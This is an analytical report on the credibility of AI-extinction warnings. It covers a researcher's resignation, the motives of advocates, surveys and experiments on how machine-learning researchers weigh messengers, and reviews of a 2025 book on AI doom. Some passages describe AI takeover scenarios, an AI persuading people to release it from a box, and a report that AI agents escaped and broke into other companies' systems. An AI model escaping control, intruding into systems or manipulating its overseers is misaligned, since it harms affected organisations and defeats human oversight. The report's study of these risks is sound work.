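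Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI and became famous. He told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, that he hoped to go into public communication about what AI will do to the world. An ambitious person might have seen resigning as a good career move, but Coxon could hardly have counted on the fame. Lichtenberg reports that when Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Gioino reported that even Soares, whom Coxon contacted a day or two beforehand, advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting.

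If Coxon were insincere, resigning would have meant giving up a nearly certain payment for a small chance of fame. The resignation is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Hinton's retirement or Soares's empty pension account.

### The reaction to Coxon's letter

Much of Coxon's letter was about what other people believe. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026).

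According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the researcher argued that the companies' safety work is too weak for the pressure it is under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He thought private companies should not make that decision alone.

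Coxon spent three years inside two companies, so he was a good witness to his colleagues' beliefs, and several of them confirmed his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are generally more worried. He said developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, but have no way to robustly align them.

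Coxon's account is weaker evidence on whether these fears are correct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he acknowledged that he was not revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe.

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Coxon was sincere but rejected his conclusion. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. He thinks many employees of the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He grants that many of them bet on AI early and have repeatedly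 predicted its abilities better than he did, but he doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next. His criticism is about competence, so the fact that Coxon lost shares is not evidence against it.

Other critics were less careful. In a reply quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". That understates Coxon's time at Anthropic, by his own account, and leaves out his years at OpenAI. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not said what anyone should do, but Coxon told TIME that the leading companies should at least agree not to speed up the use of their own models to build better ones.

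*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent.

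A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The Democrat discounted Coxon's credibility because of the prediction, not Coxon's research record. The same standard would also count against Hinton for his 10% estimate, which The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* listed among the statements supporting Coxon.

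Coxon got a bigger and faster political response than Hinton had in 2023, although Hinton is far more distinguished. Lichtenberg points out that when Hinton resigned, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them. The difference in response therefore doesn't show that research records don't matter to the public. Lichtenberg also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how repetition alone can make a belief seem more plausible. True and false warnings can both spread this way, so Coxon's 100 million views are not evidence that he is more credible than Hinton.

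### Who gains from alarm

Critics have found reasons to suspect the motives of nearly all these advocates. Even if the suspicions are correct, they don't make superintelligence any safer. They are reasons to rely less on an advocate's word, especially for claims the listener can't check.

Full-time advocates earn their living by warning about the danger. If Soares decided next year that the risk was 1%, MIRI would lose most of its purpose, and he would lose his job and much of his standing. This could bias him even if he is honest, since people can easily fail to look for evidence that would put them out of work. But MIRI had already reversed its founding aim, and Soares publicly admitted that its main research programme had largely failed, which an organisation that cared only about donations would have kept quiet.

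Many critics extend the complaint to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the work on AI risk. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reports that figures in the Trump administration attacked the movement in the week after Coxon's letter. But not all of the movement's financial interests favour alarm. Torres's *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), a hostile essay, predicts that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. The halt that MIRI wants would put much of that money at risk.

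In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel uses Coxon's links with effective altruism against him. He agrees that Coxon is technically strong and that his fear seems heartfelt. But he says that before Coxon worked on frontier models, he was a fellow at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation close to the movement in 2022. Goertzel learned of the scholarship second-hand and calls the exact figure "online gossip". If Coxon was already worried when he joined OpenAI, he might have given his warning whatever he saw there, which makes it weaker evidence that he saw something frightening. He could still be a good witness to what his colleagues told him.

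Critics suspect staff at AI laboratories of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Benthall's *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) notes that the warnings came while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics also think the companies want regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals.

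Coxon reported that staff sounded more frightened in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if the alarm were a sales pitch. Axios's journalists, who had been talking to dozens of insiders for months, also found them increasingly frightened, although conversations with journalists are not quite private. Investors may like to hear that a model is immensely powerful, but probably not that its makers have no plan for controlling its successors. David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, responded to the warning by saying that Anthropic's share offering must be paused until someone could investigate Coxon's claims. Listeners therefore have more reason to discount what employees say about how powerful their models are than what they say about how poorly they control them.

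Commercial pressure also affects whether the warning is true. Marks gives commercial incentives as one reason developers carry on despite the risk, and Coxon thinks competition will lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. A critic who says these companies would do anything for money gives a reason to doubt their employees, but also a reason to expect the carelessness that Coxon fears.

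People in the community around Yudkowsky have social reasons to agree that the risk from AI is large. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a critical account of the community, describes friendships, marriages and jobs that overlap. Someone there who came to think the risk was small might have to explain this to their employer, landlord and spouse. Duncan also describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where the organiser told the audience at the darkest point of the evening, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Nearly 500 people attended, many of them employees of organisations that build AI or try to contain it.

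Whether a warning is a costly signal depends on the speaker's community. A bank manager who predicted human extinction might lose a good deal of respect, but someone in a community worried about AI risk would lose none, and might lose some by doubting the prediction. Agreement within that community is therefore weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. Goldman makes a similar argument about followers of a guru, whose agreement adds little evidence if they believe whatever the guru says. This doesn't show that the community is wrong, since many members presumably joined because they were already worried.

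People who offer reassurance about AI risk have interests too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's message as part of a "doom loop" while his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. Elon Musk, who called the episode a psy-op, owns a competing AI company. Ignoring everyone with a stake in the answer would leave a listener with very few sources.

### Whether calling for a policy costs a scientist trust

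Some scientists avoid advocacy because they fear that taking sides will make the public trust them less. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether it does in an experiment in the summer of 2014, published in 2017. One of the team described it in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. The participants were 1,235 Americans recruited online, a nationally representative sample according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. They read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work.

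The researchers tested six versions of the post. In some, Wilson described recent evidence, discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, or urged action without saying what kind. In another he called for strict limits on carbon emissions from coal power plants, and in another he called for more nuclear power plants. Only the nuclear version reduced his credibility. Conservatives trusted him less than liberals did, whether or not he advocated anything.

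Wilson lost no credibility by proposing limits on coal plants, even though such limits are specific and would restrict an industry. Kotcher and colleagues, quoted in IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn't be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*, suggested that nuclear power was different because people who wrongly believe it is a major cause of climate change could reasonably distrust a scientist who recommends it as a cure. A call to ban superintelligence is also specific and controversial, but it doesn't have that problem, since a ban is an obvious thing to want if you think the technology would kill everyone. Soares's remark about air strikes on Canadian data centres is more likely to reduce an audience's trust.

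The experiment can't show whether Soares would lose more credibility than Hinton for making the same proposal, because it gave Wilson a scientist's biography and compared only his messages. Participants also saw just one mild post, which they rated as more scientific than political, whereas MIRI campaigns all year. The participants were members of the public, and *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats credibility with the public and with other scientists as separate concerns. A machine-learning researcher might think less of a colleague who joined a protest even if voters did not.

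Later experiments have extended the work without repeating it exactly, and none seems to have been about AI. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers, Kotcher and colleagues varied how controversial a scientist's proposal was, using flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather as topics. They also asked participants why they thought the scientist was speaking, to see whether suspicion about motives explained changes in credibility.

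Two experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists may lose credibility by openly stating their values. The effect seemed to depend partly on whether the audience shared those values and partly on whether the scientist's conclusions conflicted with them. If people judge AI researchers in the same way, their trust may be affected by the fact that Hinton spent decades hoping neural networks would succeed, and that the public has known Yudkowsky mainly as someone who fears them.

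## How machine-learning researchers respond to different messengers

Kotcher and later experimenters tested how the public judges scientists. Machine-learning researchers may care less than the public about who is making a technical argument, because they can check more of it themselves, or they may care more, because they know whose work their colleagues respect. A few small studies have recorded how these researchers react to particular warnings about AI, but none presented the same warning as coming from different authors.

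### The 2022 pilot

The earliest direct evidence is a pilot study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They randomly selected researchers from those with papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences of 2021. About 28 of them went through eight introductory pieces on AI safety and scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three scores into one ranking.

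| Rank | Author | Background in 2022 | Subject of the piece | Reading session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine-learning professor | How larger AI systems come to behave in new ways | 2 |
| 2= | Vael Gates | Interviewer of AI researchers, not a machine-learning researcher | What about 100 AI researchers think of the risk arguments | 6 |
| 2= | Sam Bowman | Researcher on language models | Why his colleagues should engage with safety | 1 |
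| 4= | John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Common arguments about alignment | 7 |
| 4= | Stuart Russell | AI professor and textbook author | A short statement of the danger | 1 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI | Current research on alignment | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at Open Philanthropy | Why deep learning could make alignment hard | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at Open Philanthropy | Existential risk from AI that seeks power | 3 |

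In written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and complained about philosophical approaches. They also disliked a focus on existential risk or fear, and wanted realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more material written by machine-learning researchers for machine-learning researchers. They had expected researchers to find such material more convincing, although people in effective altruism generally like the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith.

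This is weaker evidence of a credibility discount than it first appears. The two lowest-ranked authors did no machine-learning research, and some participants said outright that they wanted to hear from people who did. But Gates, who did none either, ranked near the top, ahead of Russell and Christiano. Christiano had helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, which OpenAI was using to make its chatbots. If participants had been judging the authors by their research records, he should have ranked well above Gates.

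Gates's talk had other advantages. It described the opinions of the participants' own colleagues, including their objections, so a sceptic would have heard sceptical views reported fairly. Participants also knew that Gates was running the study, and Gates had not yet paid them. Gates thought this made little difference, because the participants seemed quite happy to be critical in their comments.

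The participants saw every author's name, and the authors differed in much more than their research records. Cotra and Carlsmith argued most directly that AI could end in catastrophe. Steinhardt, who contrasts engineering with philosophy in his posts, spent little time on catastrophe. A researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely would probably prefer Steinhardt's posts to Carlsmith's talk even with both names removed. The pilot can't separate a dislike of philosophers from a dislike of their style or their conclusion.

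Participants also all read the pieces in the same order. They read Carlsmith's long argument in the third session and Cotra's related one right after it, when some may have been tired of the subject. By the time they reached Gates, they had seen the main arguments several times. Gates and Burns could have dealt with this by shuffling the order for each person.

Even the order of the top two is uncertain. On the question of how much they liked each piece, participants gave Steinhardt an average of 5.7 and Gates 5.4. Each average had a standard error of 0.2, which is a measure of how far it might have strayed by chance. A reader of the study worked out whether the gap was larger than chance would produce:

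t = (5.7 − 5.4) ÷ √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.06

With 29 ratings of each piece, the p-value is about 0.29, meaning that if researchers in general liked the two pieces equally, a sample of this size would show a gap at least this large about 29% of the time. The true gap could be anything from Gates leading by about 0.3 points to Steinhardt leading by about 0.9. Both calculations treat the ratings as coming from separate groups, but the same people rated both pieces. A proper test would compare each person's two scores, and could give a smaller or larger p-value. The gap between Steinhardt and Carlsmith is presumably less likely to be due to chance, but those two differed in almost every respect.

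Another reader thought the study assumed that the arguments were correct and only their presentation needed improving. They suspected that many participants knew the basic case for AI risk and didn't accept it. Gates answered that researchers and effective altruists probably have different goals, and that someone who cares mostly about their own life might rationally keep working on AI even if the risk were high. Gates's answer could explain why a researcher hears a warning and changes nothing, but not why they would call it speculative.

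Whether a claim seems speculative may depend on who makes it. People tend to find an unsupported claim thought-provoking when it comes from someone they admire, and idle when it comes from a stranger. So the complaints about philosophy and missing evidence could partly be a more respectable way of objecting to the writers. One reader suggested testing this by swapping the names on the same articles, but Gates and Burns never did so.

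### Random assignment in Field's survey

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field invited about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", read a short passage, and then rated the statements again. Each participant read only one passage, chosen at random, which avoided the problem of reading order.

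One passage came from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which Gates and Burns had also used. Another came from a famous essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who was mostly worried about technologies other than AI. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. The last came from a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, and it served as a baseline.

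Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing. None of the passages changed their views by a statistically significant amount, though their views drifted slightly towards concern. Field suggests that texts backed by an expert did somewhat better than alarming scenarios or journalism.

Random assignment doesn't establish that guess, though it is reasonable, because the four passages differed in content as well as authorship. Russell summarised a technical worry, while Aschenbrenner extended trends on a graph into a story. One participant wrote of the assigned reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," and another objected to naive extrapolation from a set of data points. Both complaints are about content, and a critic could also make them about an essay by a Turing Award winner.

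The survey was also too small to find modest effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage. If Field had compared only the final opinions of two groups that size, a gap would have needed to be about one point on the five-point scale to show up reliably. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading helps, but a five-minute passage would still need an unusually strong effect to be detected. The result is consistent with the messenger making no difference or a difference big enough to matter.

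### What researchers know about the arguments

Field also asked how well participants knew eight technical terms, half from AI safety and half from ordinary machine learning. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Of the participants, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

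| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser) | 8% | 77% |

Many researchers who dismiss MIRI's argument may never have heard the usual term for one of its central steps. Participants who knew the term were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

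Field infers that some scepticism comes from not having read the literature. The cause could equally run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included safety researchers recruited through a fellowship, who would naturally know the vocabulary and be worried. The averages Field gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered those questions.

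Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's participants agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Similarly, 43% had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimization", a standard textbook name for choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data, though many of them surely did this every week. An advocate who concludes from the 63% figure that researchers are ignorant of the danger would be reading too much into their unfamiliarity with a term.

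While 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so participants can't be divided simply into believers and sceptics. Someone could reasonably hold both opinions, for example by putting the chance of catastrophe at 3% and thinking that Yudkowsky has exaggerated it thirtyfold.

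### Hearing the case in person

In February and March 2022, before the pilot, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two of the same conferences. Gates presented them with the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Gates also presented the argument that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

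The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. Those who disagreed often said that developers would test systems before releasing them, that engineers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or that nobody would design an AI with objectives that gave it such incentives. These objections are to the argument itself and would apply whoever made it. Some of the researchers who didn't want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems, and there weren't many striking ones in early 2022.

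Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. So a person with no machine-learning research record could change some researchers' minds in a long private conversation, at least by the researchers' own account. The study had no comparison group, so Gates can't tell how many would have reported the same change after talking to an eminent computer scientist. Some of the changes may also not have been towards concern. Still, the results make it unlikely that researchers automatically ignore anyone from outside the field.

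People can raise objections and hear replies in a conversation, which they can't do with an article. Gates also asked the researchers for their opinions first, which is flattering and probably makes people more willing to listen. A campaigner who tells a conference audience that its work will kill everyone will find it harder to persuade them.

Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026. The event combined a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him, and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that the same 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

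| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The bottom row is weak evidence that experts found Soares less credible. The survey asked how much people had heard about the arguments for existential risk, so an "expert" could be a philosopher or a well-read bookseller, and a machine-learning engineer who had avoided the subject would count as a newcomer. Twenty per cent of ten people is only two, too few to show a trend. People who already knew Soares's case also had little reason to change their minds when they heard it again, whatever they thought of him. Kestin and Soares suggest that they may have better appreciated the counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing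 would understand human values better. Only a second event with the same script and a different speaker could show how much of the response was to Soares himself.

### Whether researchers reject the warning itself

Researchers may respond badly to MIRI because they disagree with its warning rather than because they distrust the people giving it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey to ask researchers for probabilities. The survey, conducted in October 2023, questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51%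 of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

MIRI's leaders put the risk somewhere above 90%, so the median researcher disagrees with them by a huge margin before considering their credibility. To move a researcher from 5% to 95%, for example, a single piece of evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 361, because the odds would have to go from 1 to 19 to 19 to 1. A warning from the selective speaker in the earlier example, which had a ratio of 3, would move the researcher from 5% to about 14%. If Hinton told this researcher that the probability was 95%, the researcher should be unconvinced by him too. Researchers would therefore be likely to respond coolly to Soares's figure even if they found him exactly as credible as Hinton.

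The mild warning is another matter, since a researcher who puts the risk at 5% could readily agree with the one-sentence statement of 2023.

A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% of those invited took part, and that researchers who consider the risk silly may not have opened the email. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. This is a rare documented case of a researcher rejecting a message because of the outlook he saw behind it, though the message was a questionnaire and not an argument. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey's 5% figure is too high. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to the main criticisms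 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and maintains that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

The most thorough critique of Grace's survey comes from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they object that the survey treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that demanding a probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They have a point about access to the future, since researchers have no experience of superintelligence to draw on. A median of 5% can look more like a measurement than it is.

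The London team asked a different question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They put it to a much larger group in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, and another 4% were about alignment and control, which MIRI would count as the same worry. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. However, according to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

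In Responsible AI UK's article about these results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, members of the team answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes beyond the evidence, because someone asked for a single greatest worry will often name the likeliest harm instead of the worst one. A researcher could expect AI to flood the next election with lies, put the chance of extinction at 10%, and honestly answer "misinformation". The survey shows that extinction is seldom researchers' greatest worry, which is compatible with Grace's median.

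The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also has a problem with who chose to reply. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people in the analysis were about 4.3% of the 99,516 invited. Researchers who think human-level AI is a fantasy might ignore a survey from AI Impacts, and those most worried about extinction might ignore one about responsibility and public attitudes, but nobody knows how large either effect is.

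Both surveys are also old by the standards of the field. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the opinions of 241 AI models with those of human researchers, but still had to use the researchers' answers from 2023. More recent evidence suggests that concern has grown, though none of it repeats the earlier questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Killing a tenth of humanity falls far short of extinction, so even the higher figure does not support MIRI's estimate of more than 90%.

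A month later, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included John Schulman, who was in the middle of the pilot's ranking, and Shengjia Zhao, who warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". In interviews described in the newsletter The Attack Surface, 20 of 25 participants ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes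 far more. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

These people chose to speak, and those who signed the July statement asked for the means to slow down, not for a halt. Still, it would be hard to argue in late 2026 that machine-learning researchers as a profession reject the warning. Many accept a version of it that assigns a much lower probability. Soares doesn't offer that version, so it is unknown whether they would accept it from him.

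### An experiment with one text and three authors

Testing how much the messenger matters would require showing researchers the same text with different descriptions of the author. The text could be a page long and make a moderate claim, for instance that training may hide an AI's unwanted goals without removing them, and that this creates a serious risk of catastrophe. One group would read that the author is a full-time advocate who has never published machine-learning research, another that the author is a former machine-learning researcher who left to campaign, and a third that the author is an active researcher. Each person should see only one version so that they don't guess the study's purpose.

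The organisers could avoid lying to anyone by having three people who fit the descriptions write the page together, so that each version could truthfully describe one of them as an author. Ideally, they would withhold the names until the end, because a reader who recognised Soares might react to his remarks about air strikes, and the experiment is meant to measure the effect of a research record.

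Including the former researcher alongside the active researcher and the advocate would separate the effect of past achievement from that of current work. If readers rated the former researcher as highly as the active one and the advocate lower, they would be giving credit for past achievement, as people seem to do with Hinton. If they rated the former researcher as low as the advocate, leaving technical work would itself be reducing advocates' credibility.

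The pilot gives a rough idea of how many readers this would take. A standard error of 0.2 with 29 ratings implies a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores) of about 1.08 points on the seven-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *d* points between two versions, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about this many readers:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.08² ÷ d²

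In Field's survey, 87 of the about 1,090 people invited (8%) got past the reading. At that rate, the experiment would need 12 or 13 invitations for each person who gets that far.

| True gap to detect | Readers per version | Readers in total | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 73 | 219 | about 2,700 |
| 0.3 points | 203 | 609 | about 7,600 |
| 0.2 points | 455 | 1,365 | about 17,100 |

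A gap of 0.3 is a sensible target because the pilot found a difference of that size between Steinhardt and Gates but was too small to confirm it. Making all three comparisons with a suitably stricter test would take about a third more readers. The spread might also be wider for a more divisive text than those two, which would require still more readers. Finding enough researchers is not the obstacle, though, since the London team emailed nearly 100,000 of them.

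Readers should rate how convincing the page is and give their own probability of catastrophe before and after reading it. The page could usefully include one claim they can check by thinking about it, such as that more resources help with almost any goal, and one they have to take on trust, such as an unpublished result from inside a company. It might be reasonable to mark the advocate down on the unpublished result, but much harder to defend doing so on the claim about resources. If 203 people read each version and the average ratings were equal, the organisers could be fairly confident that any true gap was no more than about 0.2 points.

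## How the 2025 book and earlier calls to halt AI were received

Nobody has run that experiment, but the reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* all responded to the same book by two advocates with no machine-learning record. The reviewers also explained their reasons at length, so readers can check how often they cited the advocates' credentials.

### The book's argument and remedy

Little, Brown published the book on 16 September 2025, and it reached the New York Times bestseller lists by 5 October. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without being able to read what the numbers mean. They say a system trained to succeed at hard tasks comes to act as if it wants things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. The goals it acts on may not match what its makers rewarded, just as evolution favoured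 people who had children but produced people who crave ice cream and use contraception. A superintelligence with goals of its own would outthink humanity and take the resources people need to live. They conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like present techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They propose a treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Besides the eight-chip limit, they would make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods, and governments would back the rules by threatening to bomb data centres.

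### What reviewers praised and attacked

A few reviewers directly considered whether it matters who wrote the book. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, concluded that it doesn't. She wrote that there is plenty to say about Yudkowsky as a person, but none of it is worth readers' time if humanity might be heading for extinction. She accepted that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and compared human plans for containing one to five-year-olds plotting a raid on the cookies. But she objected that the book relies on two premises it barely defends. One is that nobody can build a system that is superhuman at answering questions without also giving it long-term goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

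In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) reminded Guardian readers of Yudkowsky's earlier nanotechnology forecast and noted that Yudkowsky and his co-author do not represent the scientific consensus. But he thought a "serial doom-monger" could still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the book. He recommended it to anyone who cares about the future.

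In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus, who writes about AI policy, examines three questions behind the book's argument: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what will happen in the years before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to designing space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small mistakes can be fatal. Kraus replies that such analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The book also compares training to evolution, but Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes, whereas AI companies have many. He also thinks that developers could use cheap language models to monitor stronger systems for signs of malice, and that an AI might struggle to beat billions of other capable AIs.

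Kraus is especially doubtful about the book's story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as soon as its training ends, yet its makers do no serious safety testing and governments have no meaningful AI rules. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. By then an outside group, METR, was publishing assessments of Anthropic's models, so AI was getting more scrutiny than it does in the story. But OpenAI's agents had escaped that summer and broken into other companies' systems, so the carelessness in the story is less far-fetched than Kraus thought.

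A few reviewers mainly judged the prose. Shakeel Hashim, reviewing the book for Transformer, agreed with much of its message but found the writing smug and exhausting. He also thought that talk of bombing data centres presented the policy in the most shocking way possible, since all international agreements rest implicitly on military force. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual and complained that it never defined its terms. However, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it defines "superintelligence" on page 4 and "intelligence" on page 20.

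In his review for The Spectator, Paul Wood introduced Yudkowsky by describing a 2002 demonstration instead of giving his job title. Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and persuaded at least two people to let him out by typing messages for up to two hours. Wood wanted readers to help end what the book calls a suicide race.

| Main ground | Reviewer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The argument | Tom Whipple, The Times | Compelling and disturbingly credible |
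| The argument | Shariatmadari, The Guardian | Clear, important and hard to swallow |
| The argument | Piper, The Argument | About half right, with key premises undefended |
| The argument | Kraus, Lawfare | Intriguing but unproven |
| The argument | Gary Marcus, Times Literary Supplement | Thoughtful, but greatly overstates the danger |
| The argument | Clara Collier, Asterisk | Less coherent than the authors' earlier work |
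| The argument | Robin Hanson, on his blog | Proves far too much |
| The argument | Jacob Aron, New Scientist | Very readable but fatally flawed |
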